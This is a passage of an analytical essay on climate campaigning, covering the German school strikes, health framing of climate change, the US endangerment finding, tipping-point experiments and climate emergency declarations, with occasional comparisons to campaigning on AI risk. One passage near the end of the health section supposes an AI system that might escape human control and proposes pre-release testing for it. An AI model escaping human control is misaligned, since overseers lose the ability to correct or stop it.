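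The movement's reliance on one famous person proved a weakness. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and Israel's offensive in Gaza, Thunberg told a climate demonstration that there was "no climate justice on occupied land". The German government's commissioner against antisemitism called her statements antisemitic, and Neubauer publicly distanced herself. DW judges the episode perhaps the most serious blow the movement suffered in Germany. Many strikers had joined to support a climate policy and now had to explain whether they agreed with Thunberg about a war.

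### A danger that threatens every age

The strikers' argument depends on speakers who will probably live to see the harm and an audience that mostly won't. Climate change fits, because much of the damage will come after today's ministers have died. The argument fits advanced AI less well the sooner a catastrophe would come. One within ten years would kill ministers and schoolchildren together. The children would lose more years of life, but they couldn't accuse their elders of leaving them to face it alone. Campaigners would also have less need of young speakers, since adults can speak for themselves about a danger to their own lives.

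A future danger can apparently motivate people. In *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, participants who saw climate change as a greater threat to humanity's future were more willing to join collective action, with a correlation of about 0.5. But activism may itself lead people to see a greater threat, and the strikers themselves began to cite heat deaths once they could. For young people concerned about AI, the nearest equivalent to those deaths may be the fall in employment that some studies have found among early-career workers.

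The German ruling is the most promising legal model because it didn't require a disaster to have begun, and the judges allowed the challenge even though the law affected nearly everyone. But they could measure how much of the carbon budget the government was using up, and nobody has a comparable budget for the risk of losing control of AI.

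## Presenting climate change as a threat to health today

The school strikers began by talking about their futures, but by 2026 even they were talking about that summer's heat deaths. Public health researchers had recommended this emphasis since the late 2000s. They describe emissions and warming in terms of asthma, heatstroke, infections and hospital admissions, and they want doctors and nurses to deliver the message. In experiments, such messages usually make people feel more threatened and often raise support for climate policy, but they seldom lead people to do anything except protect themselves. Health was also the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases in the United States until the government repealed that basis in February 2026.

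### Two routes from fuel to illness

Edward Maibach, an American communication researcher, argued in *Preparing a People* that climate change threatens human health and is "not just a threat to plants, penguins, and polar bears". The idea was to connect an unfamiliar problem with risks people already take seriously, such as asthma and food poisoning. *Communication research to improve engagement with climate change and human health* reported that, as late as 2014, 61% of Americans had given little or no thought to how warming might affect health. Health professionals are also trusted messengers, especially for people who worry little about the climate, according to *The Impact of Public Health Messages on Audience Engagement* (2025).

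Health campaigns combine two causes of illness, warming and air pollution from fossil fuels. Warming makes people ill through heat, wildfire smoke, longer pollen seasons and the spread of ticks and mosquitoes. Burning coal, oil and gas also releases fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, which would damage the lungs and hearts of people who breathe them even if carbon dioxide caused no warming.

Air pollution harms people near its source and soon after its release, so it lacks the distance that made climate change hard to campaign on. Closing a coal plant prevents a tiny amount of warming, a benefit spread across the whole world, but people living nearby breathe cleaner air within days, whatever other countries do. Wuyue Yu and George Thurston (2023) found that when a plant near Pittsburgh that baked coal for steelmaking closed in 2016, weekly emergency visits for heart disease among nearby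 residents immediately fell by about 42%.

Air pollution kills more people than heat does. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly assessment of climate and health in a leading medical journal, estimated in its 2025 edition that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Heat would have killed some of them without any warming. The same edition attributed about 2.5 million deaths in 2022 to air pollution from fossil fuels. A campaigner who wants the largest number will talk about air pollution deaths, which are a reason to cut fossil fuels but not an effect of climate change.

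### What readers made of the messages

For *Reframing climate change as a public health issue* (2010), Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues interviewed 70 Americans from six groups, ranging from the "Alarmed" to the "Dismissive", who deny that warming is a problem. Participants read a one-page essay on climate and health, marking helpful sentences in green and confusing or unhelpful ones in pink. The Alarmed and the "Concerned" clearly liked the essay, and the "Doubtful" showed no clear reaction. About a third of the comments from the Dismissive were that it was biased or alarmist.

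Yet all six groups approved of the sentences about cleaner energy and towns where people can walk or cycle, though the suggestion to eat less meat was less popular. Five of the six found the passage on the health benefits of climate policies clearer and more useful than the passage on health threats, and the difference was largest among the Dismissive. The benefits always came after the threats, so the order may explain part of the difference. Kotcher, Feldman and colleagues (2021) reported similar results from a much larger test in *Advocacy messages about climate and health are more effective*. They asked 7,596 American adults to compare messages assembled from interchangeable parts, in 360 combinations. Information about solutions had the most influence. The best message said that climate change worsens air quality, then that clean energy would improve people's health, and then that most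 Americans support it and many are campaigning for it.

Health also provoked less anger than national security, another frame that campaigners had hoped would reach conservatives. In December 2010, 1,127 Americans from the same six groups read a news article about climate change that stressed the environment, health or national security, and clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. Overall, the health article produced the least anger and the most hope, although the difference in hope was only marginally significant. The Doubtful and the Dismissive reacted most angrily to the national security article, perhaps because they felt it was exploiting something they valued. The researchers compared only the feelings the articles provoked, not whether they raised support for any policy.

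*How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts* (Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on how long the effects last. In early 2017, 1,853 Americans read eight short essays, each on a different kind of harm, while 401 others read nothing. Afterwards, readers rated global warming about half a point worse for health on an 11-point scale. The shift was 0.85 points among people who called themselves somewhat conservative and 0.31 among the very liberal, most of whom already thought it harmful. Worry rose by only 0.10 on a 4-point scale. The control group did not answer the questions a second time that day, so part of the change may have come from readers guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

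Two to three weeks later, 59% of the participants answered again, and most of the effects had disappeared. Readers were still more certain of their view about health, and moderate readers were more worried than moderates who had read nothing. But very conservative readers now rated the issue 0.42 points less important, on a 5-point scale, than very conservative people in the control group. Only 227 people remained in that group, so the results for each political camp are uncertain. Readers were no more likely than other participants to want governments to do more.

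### Tests outside the United States

Most of this research is American, but in an October 2020 experiment, 7,512 people in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States chose which of two messages made them more likely to support climate policy. Messages about the environment did well in all five countries, and health messages did well in all but Germany, where their effect was uncertain. People unconcerned about climate change were more likely to choose a message if it was about health, and in the United States environmental messages put them off. Messages about the whole world did better than messages about "you personally", although some researchers recommend health because it feels personal. These results rely on participants judging their own reactions, during a pandemic. PHPRU, a British public health research unit, suggests combining health and the environment in a message about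 protecting the essentials of life, such as food and water.

An even larger trial, with more than 30,000 participants, took place in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa in September and October 2025. The Climate Opinion Research Exchange ran it for Wellcome, a British health charity, and compared 12 health messages with four traditional climate messages, according to the Mail & Guardian. The Global Climate and Health Alliance's *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026) states that information about health shifted attitudes "twice as often" as other information, and quotes a Wellcome adviser who called it "twice as effective". These claims differ, because a message can succeed twice as often while changing opinion by only a point or two each time. ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* (2026) claims that a focus on health "doubles public support", but support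 in India could not have doubled, because 66% already wanted more government action.

Messages of this kind usually have modest effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

### More support, little action

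*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, which reviewed 54 studies up to May 2025, gives the most balanced picture. People felt more threatened after health messages than after environmental or economic ones. Nine experiments compared health messages with environmental ones. Policy support was higher after the health message in five of them and no different in the other four. The evidence is poor, partly because researchers left out details. Only eight of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of five standards.

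Health messages most reliably led people to protect themselves, for example by checking the air quality or closing the windows, and were much less effective at prompting political action. In four trials, people could take a step such as clicking through to a petition. The health message made no difference in two of them, and in the other two fewer people acted than after an ordinary climate message. This may be because people who feel personally threatened would rather not think about the subject, or because they treat it as a private problem, as the New Zealand farmers did with drought.

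The results for conservatives are mixed. Some American studies found larger effects on them than on liberals, whose scores were often already high, while others found no difference. The health message may also lose its advantage when opponents reply, as they usually do outside experiments. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* describes an experiment in which the message worked less well when people also read one denying climate change, especially among conservatives. Wellcome also warned in 2023 that dwelling on the most vulnerable patients can reduce concern among people who feel safe themselves.

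### The endangerment finding

The health argument had its greatest effect on officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whom no message experiment would sample. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency must limit a pollutant from new vehicles if it judges that the pollutant may endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants. In December 2009 the EPA concluded in its "endangerment finding" that six of these gases were dangerous. Maibach and colleagues list the health threats the agency cited, including worse air quality, higher temperatures, extreme weather, and more germs in food and water.

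That reached the top of the ladder of outcomes, because the endangerment finding obliged the government to limit emissions from cars and led towards limits on power stations. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton (2026), a lawyer who wanted the finding revoked, calls it "the fundamental underpinning" of all the later rules.

The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026. It argued mainly that the law covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not through the global climate. It also said that limits on vehicles would be futile because they would barely affect global temperatures, much as RWE had called its own emissions a drop in the ocean. Opponents filed the first legal challenge on 18 February, and dozens of states, cities and environmental groups joined in.

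The case has moved slowly. In April the federal appeals court in Washington set deadlines only for preliminary motions, and on 29 July most of the challengers asked it to pause the case for 30 days. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their complaint that the EPA changed its analysis of futility between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had not disclosed. Menton accuses the challengers of stalling, and suspects that the court will let the case drag on until a Democratic president could take office in 2029. Delay may well benefit the challengers, but they have a serious argument if the EPA replaced its evidence after the public had commented. In mid-August the court still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog also hostile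 to the finding.

In June the same court upheld tighter national limits on soot, although the Trump administration had asked it to strike them down (Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). The two cases raise different legal questions, but for now American law still protects people's lungs from soot while no longer recognizing that greenhouse gases endanger their health.

Governments at the UN climate talks have been more willing to address the health effects of climate change than to discuss fossil fuels, since a focus on health threatens oil producers less. The Dubai summit of 2023 was the first with a day devoted to health and an international declaration on it (Scimex's *People may support climate action more strongly*). More than 120 countries endorsed the declaration, which did not mention fossil fuels. The Belém Health Action Plan, which Brazil launched at the 2025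 summit, is about preparing health services for a warmer climate.

### One girl's death certificate

Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah lived about 25 metres from the South Circular, one of London's busiest roads. She had severe asthma and went to hospital nearly 30 times in three years before she died in February 2013, aged nine. An inquest in 2014 gave the cause as acute respiratory failure and did not consider air pollution.

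Her mother, Rosamund, kept looking for an explanation. Stephen Holgate, an asthma specialist, compared Ella's medical history with readings from pollution monitors near her home and found that many of her hospital admissions coincided with spikes in pollution. Because of this evidence, the High Court ordered a new inquest. In December 2020 the coroner, Philip Barlow, concluded that Ella had "died of asthma contributed to by exposure to excessive air pollution", and that traffic was the main source. Hers was the first British death certificate to name air pollution as a cause.

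Doctors can seldom say that pollution caused a particular death, for the same reason that nobody could say that warming had starved the bear on Somerset Island. But Ella had been ill so often that Holgate could compare her good weeks with her bad ones, so her own medical history provided a baseline that most victims lack. An inquest also has to establish only what is more likely than not, and doesn't have to decide who is liable.

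The verdict gave clean air campaigners a child's name and an official document to cite. The coroner then recommended legally binding limits on fine particles in line with World Health Organization guidelines. In 2023 the government set a target for England of 10 micrograms per cubic metre by 2040, twice the guideline at the time. A bill known as "Ella's law", which would make clean air a human right, passed the House of Lords but not the Commons.

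### From temperature to deaths

Researchers can now estimate how many people a heatwave killed almost as fast as they can attribute the heatwave to climate change. In July 2025, a week after a ten-day heatwave ended, a team from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published estimates that the heat had killed about 2,300 people in 12 European cities. The team attributed about 1,500 of those deaths to climate change.

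The researchers started with the temperature in each city on each day, and with an estimate of how much cooler that day would have been without warming, which was between 1°C and 4°C. They also needed to know how dangerous each temperature is. Earlier research had compared years of daily deaths with daily temperatures, city by city and for different age groups, and produced curves that show how much the risk of dying rises as the day gets hotter. If B is the number of deaths expected on a day at the safest temperature, and R(T) is the risk at temperature T relative to that day, then

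heat deaths = B × (R(T) − 1)

and, if warming added w degrees,

heat deaths due to warming = B × (R(T) − R(T − w)).

In a hypothetical city, 100 people die on a day at the safest temperature. The risk of death is 1.3 times as high at 35°C and 1.1 times as high at 32°C, so heat kills 30 people on a 35°C day and 10 on a 32°C day. If a 35°C day would have reached only 32°C without warming, then warming caused 20 of the 30 heat deaths. Those three degrees account for two-thirds of the deaths because risk rises steeply at high temperatures. The method uses the whole curve relating temperature to risk, so it avoids the error of multiplying the damage by a fraction of attributable risk.

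The toll of 2,300 was calculated rather than counted from individual deaths. The curves behind it describe how people coped with heat in the past, so the estimate will be too high if a city has since opened cool rooms or bought air conditioners. Some of the dead were frail and might have lived only a few weeks longer. Campaigners also need to distinguish total heat deaths, such as the 16,000 that German strikers blamed on the heat of 2026, from the smaller number due to warming.

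A better objection from opponents is that cold kills more Europeans than heat does. Pierre Masselot and colleagues (2023) estimated that cold causes about 204,000 deaths a year in 854 European cities, and heat about 20,000. Warming prevents some cold deaths, and a study of one heatwave doesn't account for that. Masselot and colleagues (2025) later projected that the rise in heat deaths would outweigh the fall in cold deaths across Europe unless cities adapt very strongly. This is a good answer, but it relies on a forecast, and campaigners had turned to health partly to avoid relying on forecasts.

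### Cleaner air or a cooler climate?

The main difficulty with presenting climate change as a health threat is that the most persuasive stories may win support for cleaner air without winning any for climate policy. Ella died from traffic fumes, while nobody can name any of the 1,500 people in the heat study.

The two aims have already conflicted in Britain. From 2001, the government taxed cars by their carbon dioxide emissions, which favoured diesel because diesel engines burn less fuel. By 2012, about half of new cars were diesels. Diesels of that period emitted far more nitrogen dioxide than petrol cars, so the climate policy worsened the air beside roads like Ella's. London later did the opposite with its low-emission zone, which charges the most polluting vehicles but lets most petrol cars built since 2006 in free, however much carbon dioxide they emit.

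Filters can make air safer to breathe without slowing climate change. A coal power station can remove most of the sulphur from its smoke and still emit as much carbon dioxide as before. Sulphur pollution also forms particles that reflect sunlight, so removing it exposes warming they had masked. Bjørn Samset and colleagues (2025) estimated that East Asia's clean-up, which began around 2010 and was mostly China's, had added about 0.07°C to global temperature. Although it wasn't climate policy, the clean-up was still worth doing because the dirty air was killing people.

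Supporters of the health frame reply that a single measure can serve both aims, since replacing coal with wind or solar power cuts both soot and carbon dioxide. Jason West and colleagues (2013) valued the lives that cleaner air would save at $50–380 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, more than they expected the cuts to cost in 2030 and 2050. People also seem able to connect health with energy choices. In an experiment described in *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, 1,644 adults read about the health effects of air pollution and then became more opposed to new fossil fuel power stations and more favourable to clean energy.

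The reply holds for measures that replace the fuel, but not for those that clean up the smoke. If campaigners ask only for "clean air", politicians and engineers may reasonably choose filters because they are cheaper. Campaigners do better to name the measure they want, as the best message in Kotcher and colleagues' 2021 experiment did when it moved from bad air to clean energy.

The technique therefore needs a harm that people suffer now and a remedy that also reduces the future danger. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk can point to some present harms, including deaths linked to chatbots, but many of the obvious remedies would do little about the future danger. A company can train its chatbot to handle suicidal users better, or block fake sexual images, and carry on building more powerful systems as before. A law that let independent testers examine a system before release, and let a regulator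 withdraw it afterwards, could do more. It could prevent some deaths now, and it would also apply to a system that might escape human control, provided the testers looked for that as well. The link would still be looser than it is for coal, because burning coal always produces both soot and carbon dioxide, so replacing it reduces both.

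## Tipping points, deadlines and climate emergency declarations

Unlike health campaigners, who point to people who are ill now, other campaigners accept that most of the damage will come later but argue that the chance to prevent it will end soon. Since the mid-2000s they have warned of tipping points, set deadlines such as "twelve years" and persuaded more than 2,000 governments, nearly all local, to declare a climate emergency. In experiments, a threshold helps groups cooperate if they know almost exactly where it is, but nobody knows this for the climate. Calling climate change an emergency has hardly changed what readers think, and many councils that declared an emergency did less than they had promised.

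### How an ice sheet tips

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks keep changing it, and the change is hard to reverse. The Greenland ice sheet probably has one. The ice is up to three kilometres thick, so its surface is high enough to sit in cold air. Air is roughly 0.65°C warmer for every 100 metres closer to sea level, so if melting lowers the surface by 150 metres, the ice there is in air about 1°C warmer and melts faster, even without further emissions. Snowfall can make up for some melting, but beyond a certain amount of warming it can't, and the surface keeps sinking even if the climate stops warming. Returning to the earlier temperature might not bring the ice back, because the surface would by then be too low and too warm for snow to build up.

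Melting the whole Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by about seven metres, probably over thousands of years. But people could warm the planet past the threshold for that melt within decades, so the last chance to prevent it may come while today's ministers are still in office.

Tipping points also gave campaigners an answer to power station owners who say that closing one plant would make no difference. The climate scientist James Hansen once told a state regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025, *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*). That is possible, but any particular plant is very unlikely to make the difference. The argument depends on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous harm, which is reasonable but no easier to picture than half a trillionth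 of a degree of warming.

### The coral announcement of 2025

On 13 October 2025 the University of Exeter and its partners published a Global Tipping Points report, with contributions from 160 scientists. Its main finding was that warm-water coral reefs were passing their tipping point, the first part of the Earth system to do so. Hot water makes corals expel the algae that feed them, and they starve if the heat lasts. The National Oceanography Centre (2025) puts the tipping point for reefs between 1°C and 1.5°C of warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C, and current warming at about 1.4°C. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of the world's reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching.

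Scientists involved in the report described the finding with different degrees of certainty. Tim Lenton of Exeter, one of its editors, said in the Guardian's *Planet’s 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says* that the dieback was "already under way" and that tipping points were no longer a future risk. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who wrote the coral chapter, were more guarded. They said in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025) that they were "not saying everything is now lost" and that reefs could survive at a meaningful scale if warming fell back below 1.2°C. Some coverage went further than either, such as Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), whose headline is hard to reconcile with the chapter writers' hope that reefs could recover.

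McField and colleagues also had to explain why they hadn't made the announcement in 2023, when warming had already passed 1.2°C. They cited the mass bleaching since then, a year above 1.5°C and growing evidence that temperatures would stay there. Those are good reasons for more alarm, but they show that the announcement followed a build-up of evidence and didn't mark the day reefs crossed a line.

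Other reef scientists doubted that there was a single threshold. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs were declining but thought some corals could adapt and some reefs might remain viable even at 2°C of warming. A single reef can tip because seaweed that covers dead coral makes it hard for young corals to settle. But if thousands of reefs tip at different temperatures, the overall pattern may look like a steady decline. Pep Canadell, who heads a project that tracks the world's carbon emissions, told Science Media Centre Spain that the damage was a compelling reason to cut emissions, however one defines a tipping point.

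### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

Economists and biologists have run experiments with real money to test whether a threshold makes people cooperate. In the first well-known one, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave German students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund had reached €120 after the last round, everyone kept the money they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, the players risked losing everything they had left, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group.

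A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. No group reached the target at the 10% risk, which was reasonable because paying half of one's money to avoid a one in ten chance of loss is a bad bargain. One of ten groups succeeded at 50%. At 90%, cooperation would have left everyone much better off, but only five of ten groups reached the target, and the other five narrowly missed it.

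Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the target, as they did in Milinski's game. They put 400 students into groups of ten and didn't mention the climate to them. Each player could give the group up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each chip given paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge an amount, though neither was binding.

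Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss avoided the loss. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group suffered the loss. Those groups proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than the others, but gave about half as much, an average of 77 chips compared with 151.

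The incentives explain the collapse. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 to give the last 15 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional expensive chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1, but its buyer gains only €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays each player. The group gains €2, so each player wants someone else to buy it.

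The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range W chips wide, an expensive chip pays for its buyer only when

€0.05 + €15 / W ≥ €1, or W ≤ 15.8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how uncertainty about a tipping point affects cooperation, using a game in which groups contributed chips to avoid catastrophe. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups gave enough to be completely safe, and the others had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided it.

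Better science could in principle narrow the range of possible tipping points in time to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran Milinski's game in Australia with a target that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the target was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range made no significant difference to what people paid. The narrower one raised average payments from $101 to $124, more than groups paid when they knew the target was $120, though some groups still fell short. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, found that players who didn't know when the game would end gave more at the start but shared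 the cost less equally.

The players were mostly students playing for small sums, and they all had the same amount to lose. Countries differ in wealth and exposure, and some profit from selling oil. The games therefore probably make cooperation look easier than it is for countries, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

### Why real thresholds are uncertain

Scientists can't experiment on the whole Earth to find out when its ice sheets would collapse, so they rely on models and traces of past climates, which give wide ranges. One estimate that Barrett and Dannenberg cite puts the threshold for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and the concentration has already passed 420. Even if governments knew the precise threshold in degrees, they wouldn't know exactly how much they could emit, because nobody knows precisely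 how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes.

The uncertainty is even wider for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north towards Europe. The circulation depends on cold, salty water sinking in the far north, and Grist describes how fresh meltwater from Greenland could disrupt it. Kopp and colleagues quote a review that puts the circulation's threshold anywhere from 1.4°C to 8°C of warming, with low confidence. There may be no single threshold, because in at least some climate models the same emissions lead to collapse in one run but not in another. Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, notes that for many tipping points it is hard to assign any probability at all. Diplomats can't reduce that uncertainty to a narrow range.

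### Where "twelve years" came from

A date is easier to grasp than a temperature. In October 2018 the IPCC published the report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had requested in Paris. It estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the current rate. The *Guardian* ran a headline saying the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy et al., 2019) traces the 12-year slogan to the lower end of that range. The IPCC also found that carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by the same year, 2030, in scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C.

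The slogan left out the later 22 years of the range. It also made 1.5°C sound like a cliff edge, although governments had negotiated that number and the damage increases with every fraction of a degree below and above it. Some people may have concluded that nothing needed doing for twelve years, whereas emissions fell almost immediately in the scenarios. Myles Allen, the physicist who pioneered event attribution and helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

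The early date now looks about right as a forecast of temperature. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and McField and colleagues expect the long-term average to pass that level within a decade. Trouble will come if 2030 arrives without the sudden catastrophe that many people thought scientists had predicted.

Asayama and colleagues feared that people would then stop believing climate scientists. They also thought that a deadline would tempt politicians to extend it. Governments could redefine success as returning to 1.5°C after overshooting it, or spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would hold down the temperature without cutting emissions. But the researchers accepted that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and they listed the school strikes among the campaigns that followed it.

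It is less certain that missed deadlines damage credibility. Kopp and colleagues share the worry, but they base it on research into false alarms about the weather and present it as a hypothesis to test. An earlier deadline shows why the answer isn't obvious. In 2017 seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate, and that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what campaigners should say now that the date had passed. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then rose again, and the UN now expects warming to exceed 1.5°C, so the warning was largely right about the lower of the two Paris limits. But after calling 2020 the crucial year, the seven had to explain why 2021 was still worth fighting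 for.

### From Darebin to Westminster

In December 2016 Darebin, a council in suburban Melbourne, became the first government body in the world to declare a climate emergency. The council explains in *DCC Climate Emergency Councils Resource* (2019) that residents had told it they were fed up with every level of government failing to act. Few others followed until late 2018, when the IPCC report came out and Extinction Rebellion formed in Britain.

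Extinction Rebellion's first demand was that the government "tell the truth" by declaring an emergency. It also wanted net zero emissions by 2025 and a citizens' assembly to decide how to meet that target. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and a bridge in central London for over a week, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons approved a non-binding opposition motion declaring an environment and climate emergency.

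Within two months Parliament had made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement. Extinction Rebellion deserves only part of the credit, because ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the blockades began. The protests probably made the decision easier, but the protesters had demanded net zero by 2025. A citizens' assembly met in 2020, but it could only give advice.

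Councils made more declarations, and local Extinction Rebellion groups often pressed for them. IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action* reports that 281 of Britain's 408 local authorities were listed in a database of declarations by May 2020. *UK*, a page on the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration, counts more than 2,300 declarations in 40 countries by 2025.

### What councils did next

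In the Australian state of Victoria, 34 of the 39 councils that declared a climate emergency between 2016 and 2022 produced a dedicated climate plan, according to an academic study reported in Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*, but the study didn't measure emissions. In Britain, the Environmental Law Foundation reviewed 376 authorities and found that about 79% had declared an emergency, but that many needed to take their targets much more seriously when making decisions (Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*). When campaigners scored British councils on what they had done, the average was 32%, according to The MJ, a local government magazine. The campaigners blamed a lack of money and changes in national policy as well as the councils themselves.

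The most favourable figures on emissions don't show that declarations worked. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* found that emissions per person fell by 9.3% between 2017 and 2019 in British areas aiming for net zero by 2030, and by 5.9% in areas aiming for 2050. But most British councils declared an emergency in 2019, so much of that fall came before the declarations. Places that were already cutting emissions may have set earlier targets. Maennig and Rohde's *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* used a better design. It compared changes over time in German districts with and without declarations, and found no significant difference in the market share of electric cars. That is a narrow test, since a district has little control over which cars people buy.

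A new majority can also cancel a declaration in one evening. Durham's council did so in July 2025, soon after the right-wing party Reform UK won control of it, and declared a "social care emergency" instead. Kent followed in September. Port Macquarie-Hastings in Australia revoked its declaration in 2022 but kept its climate programme and only removed the word "emergency" from the policy, so its councillors evidently objected more to the word than to the programme.

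### Emergency, crisis or plain climate change

News organisations had adopted the same vocabulary. In May 2019 the *Guardian* began to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" because its editor thought "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle". *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested the three terms by showing more than 2,300 people short news posts that were identical except for the term. The wording had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies or intentions to act. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less important, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). An earlier experiment in Taiwan found that "crisis" backfired among conservatives, but Feldman and Hart found no such effect (Grist).

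A later American survey found that people were more concerned about "climate change" and "global warming" than about a "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", perhaps because they knew the older terms better (Nieman Lab's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024)). Overall tone may matter more than single words. Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026) summarises an experiment with real headlines, in which people who read versions that stressed opportunity instead of disaster felt better, remembered more and were more willing to share the story. These findings don't show how years of reading about an emergency affect people, but there is little evidence that the word itself makes readers more concerned.

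### Does disruption put people off?

Like declarations, road blockades signalled an emergency, but some people worried that they would turn the public against the cause. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial that tested this with real news articles. The researchers collected mainstream coverage of disruptive environmental protests over two years and drew 100 articles at random, favouring those with more readers. Many were about Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. Each of 2,573 adults read one article, while 649 others read none.

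The share of people who named the environment as one of the country's main problems rose by 13%, apparently percentage points, from 13%. Support for three policies, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by 3% from 47%. But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change. The activists' behaviour and the journalist's description of them made little detectable difference.

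The preliminary results are evidence against the fear that disruption destroys support for climate policy, but they don't show that disruption works better than other ways of getting into the news. The comparison group read nothing, so any article about the environment might have had the same effect by reminding people that it was a problem. The fall in environmentalist identity could also matter later, because people who see themselves as environmentalists tend to do more for the environment. The researchers leaned towards considering the policy gain more important. Of twelve colleagues they polled, six agreed, one disagreed and five couldn't decide.

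### Does talk of tipping points confuse people?

Kopp and colleagues want scientists to use the term "tipping point" much less, partly because they think it covers things with little in common. The loss of an ice sheet reinforces itself and is irreversible but takes centuries, while Arctic summer sea ice shrinks roughly in proportion to warming and could grow back. People also confuse physical thresholds with political targets, and surveys in 2017 found that even participants in the UN talks often did so. Anyone who believes that 1.5°C is a tipping point may give up once the world passes it.

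Kopp and colleagues also argue that talk of tipping points frightens people without giving them anything to do. Governments often act after a visible disaster, but an ocean current may pass its threshold without anyone noticing. The direct evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. In a British survey, people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general and were more doubtful that society could respond effectively to them. In an experiment, people who read about sudden, nonlinear change felt as able to control climate change as people who read about gradual change. That suggests the term is not especially useful but doesn't show that it does harm.

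Lenton originally argued that tipping points would give governments the scientific basis they needed for temperature limits. He and his colleagues now pair each warning with "positive tipping points", at which a cleaner technology becomes so cheap or attractive that it spreads by itself, as solar panels and electric cars have begun to do. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *World reaches first climate tipping point* (2025) presents them as the way to avoid catastrophe. This gives people something to do, which answers half of the criticism, although a government could subsidise electric cars without knowing about the threat to coral. Manjana Milkoreit, a sociologist who contributed to the 2025 report, argues in ScienceAlert's *Mass coral die-offs confirm first breach of a major climate tipping point* that people should face the risks even though doing so is emotionally hard.

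The games offer better support for talking about thresholds. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. So scientists who believe a threshold exists have a practical reason to mention it, besides honesty, but they shouldn't expect fear of it to hold an agreement together.

### A believable threshold and something to do before it

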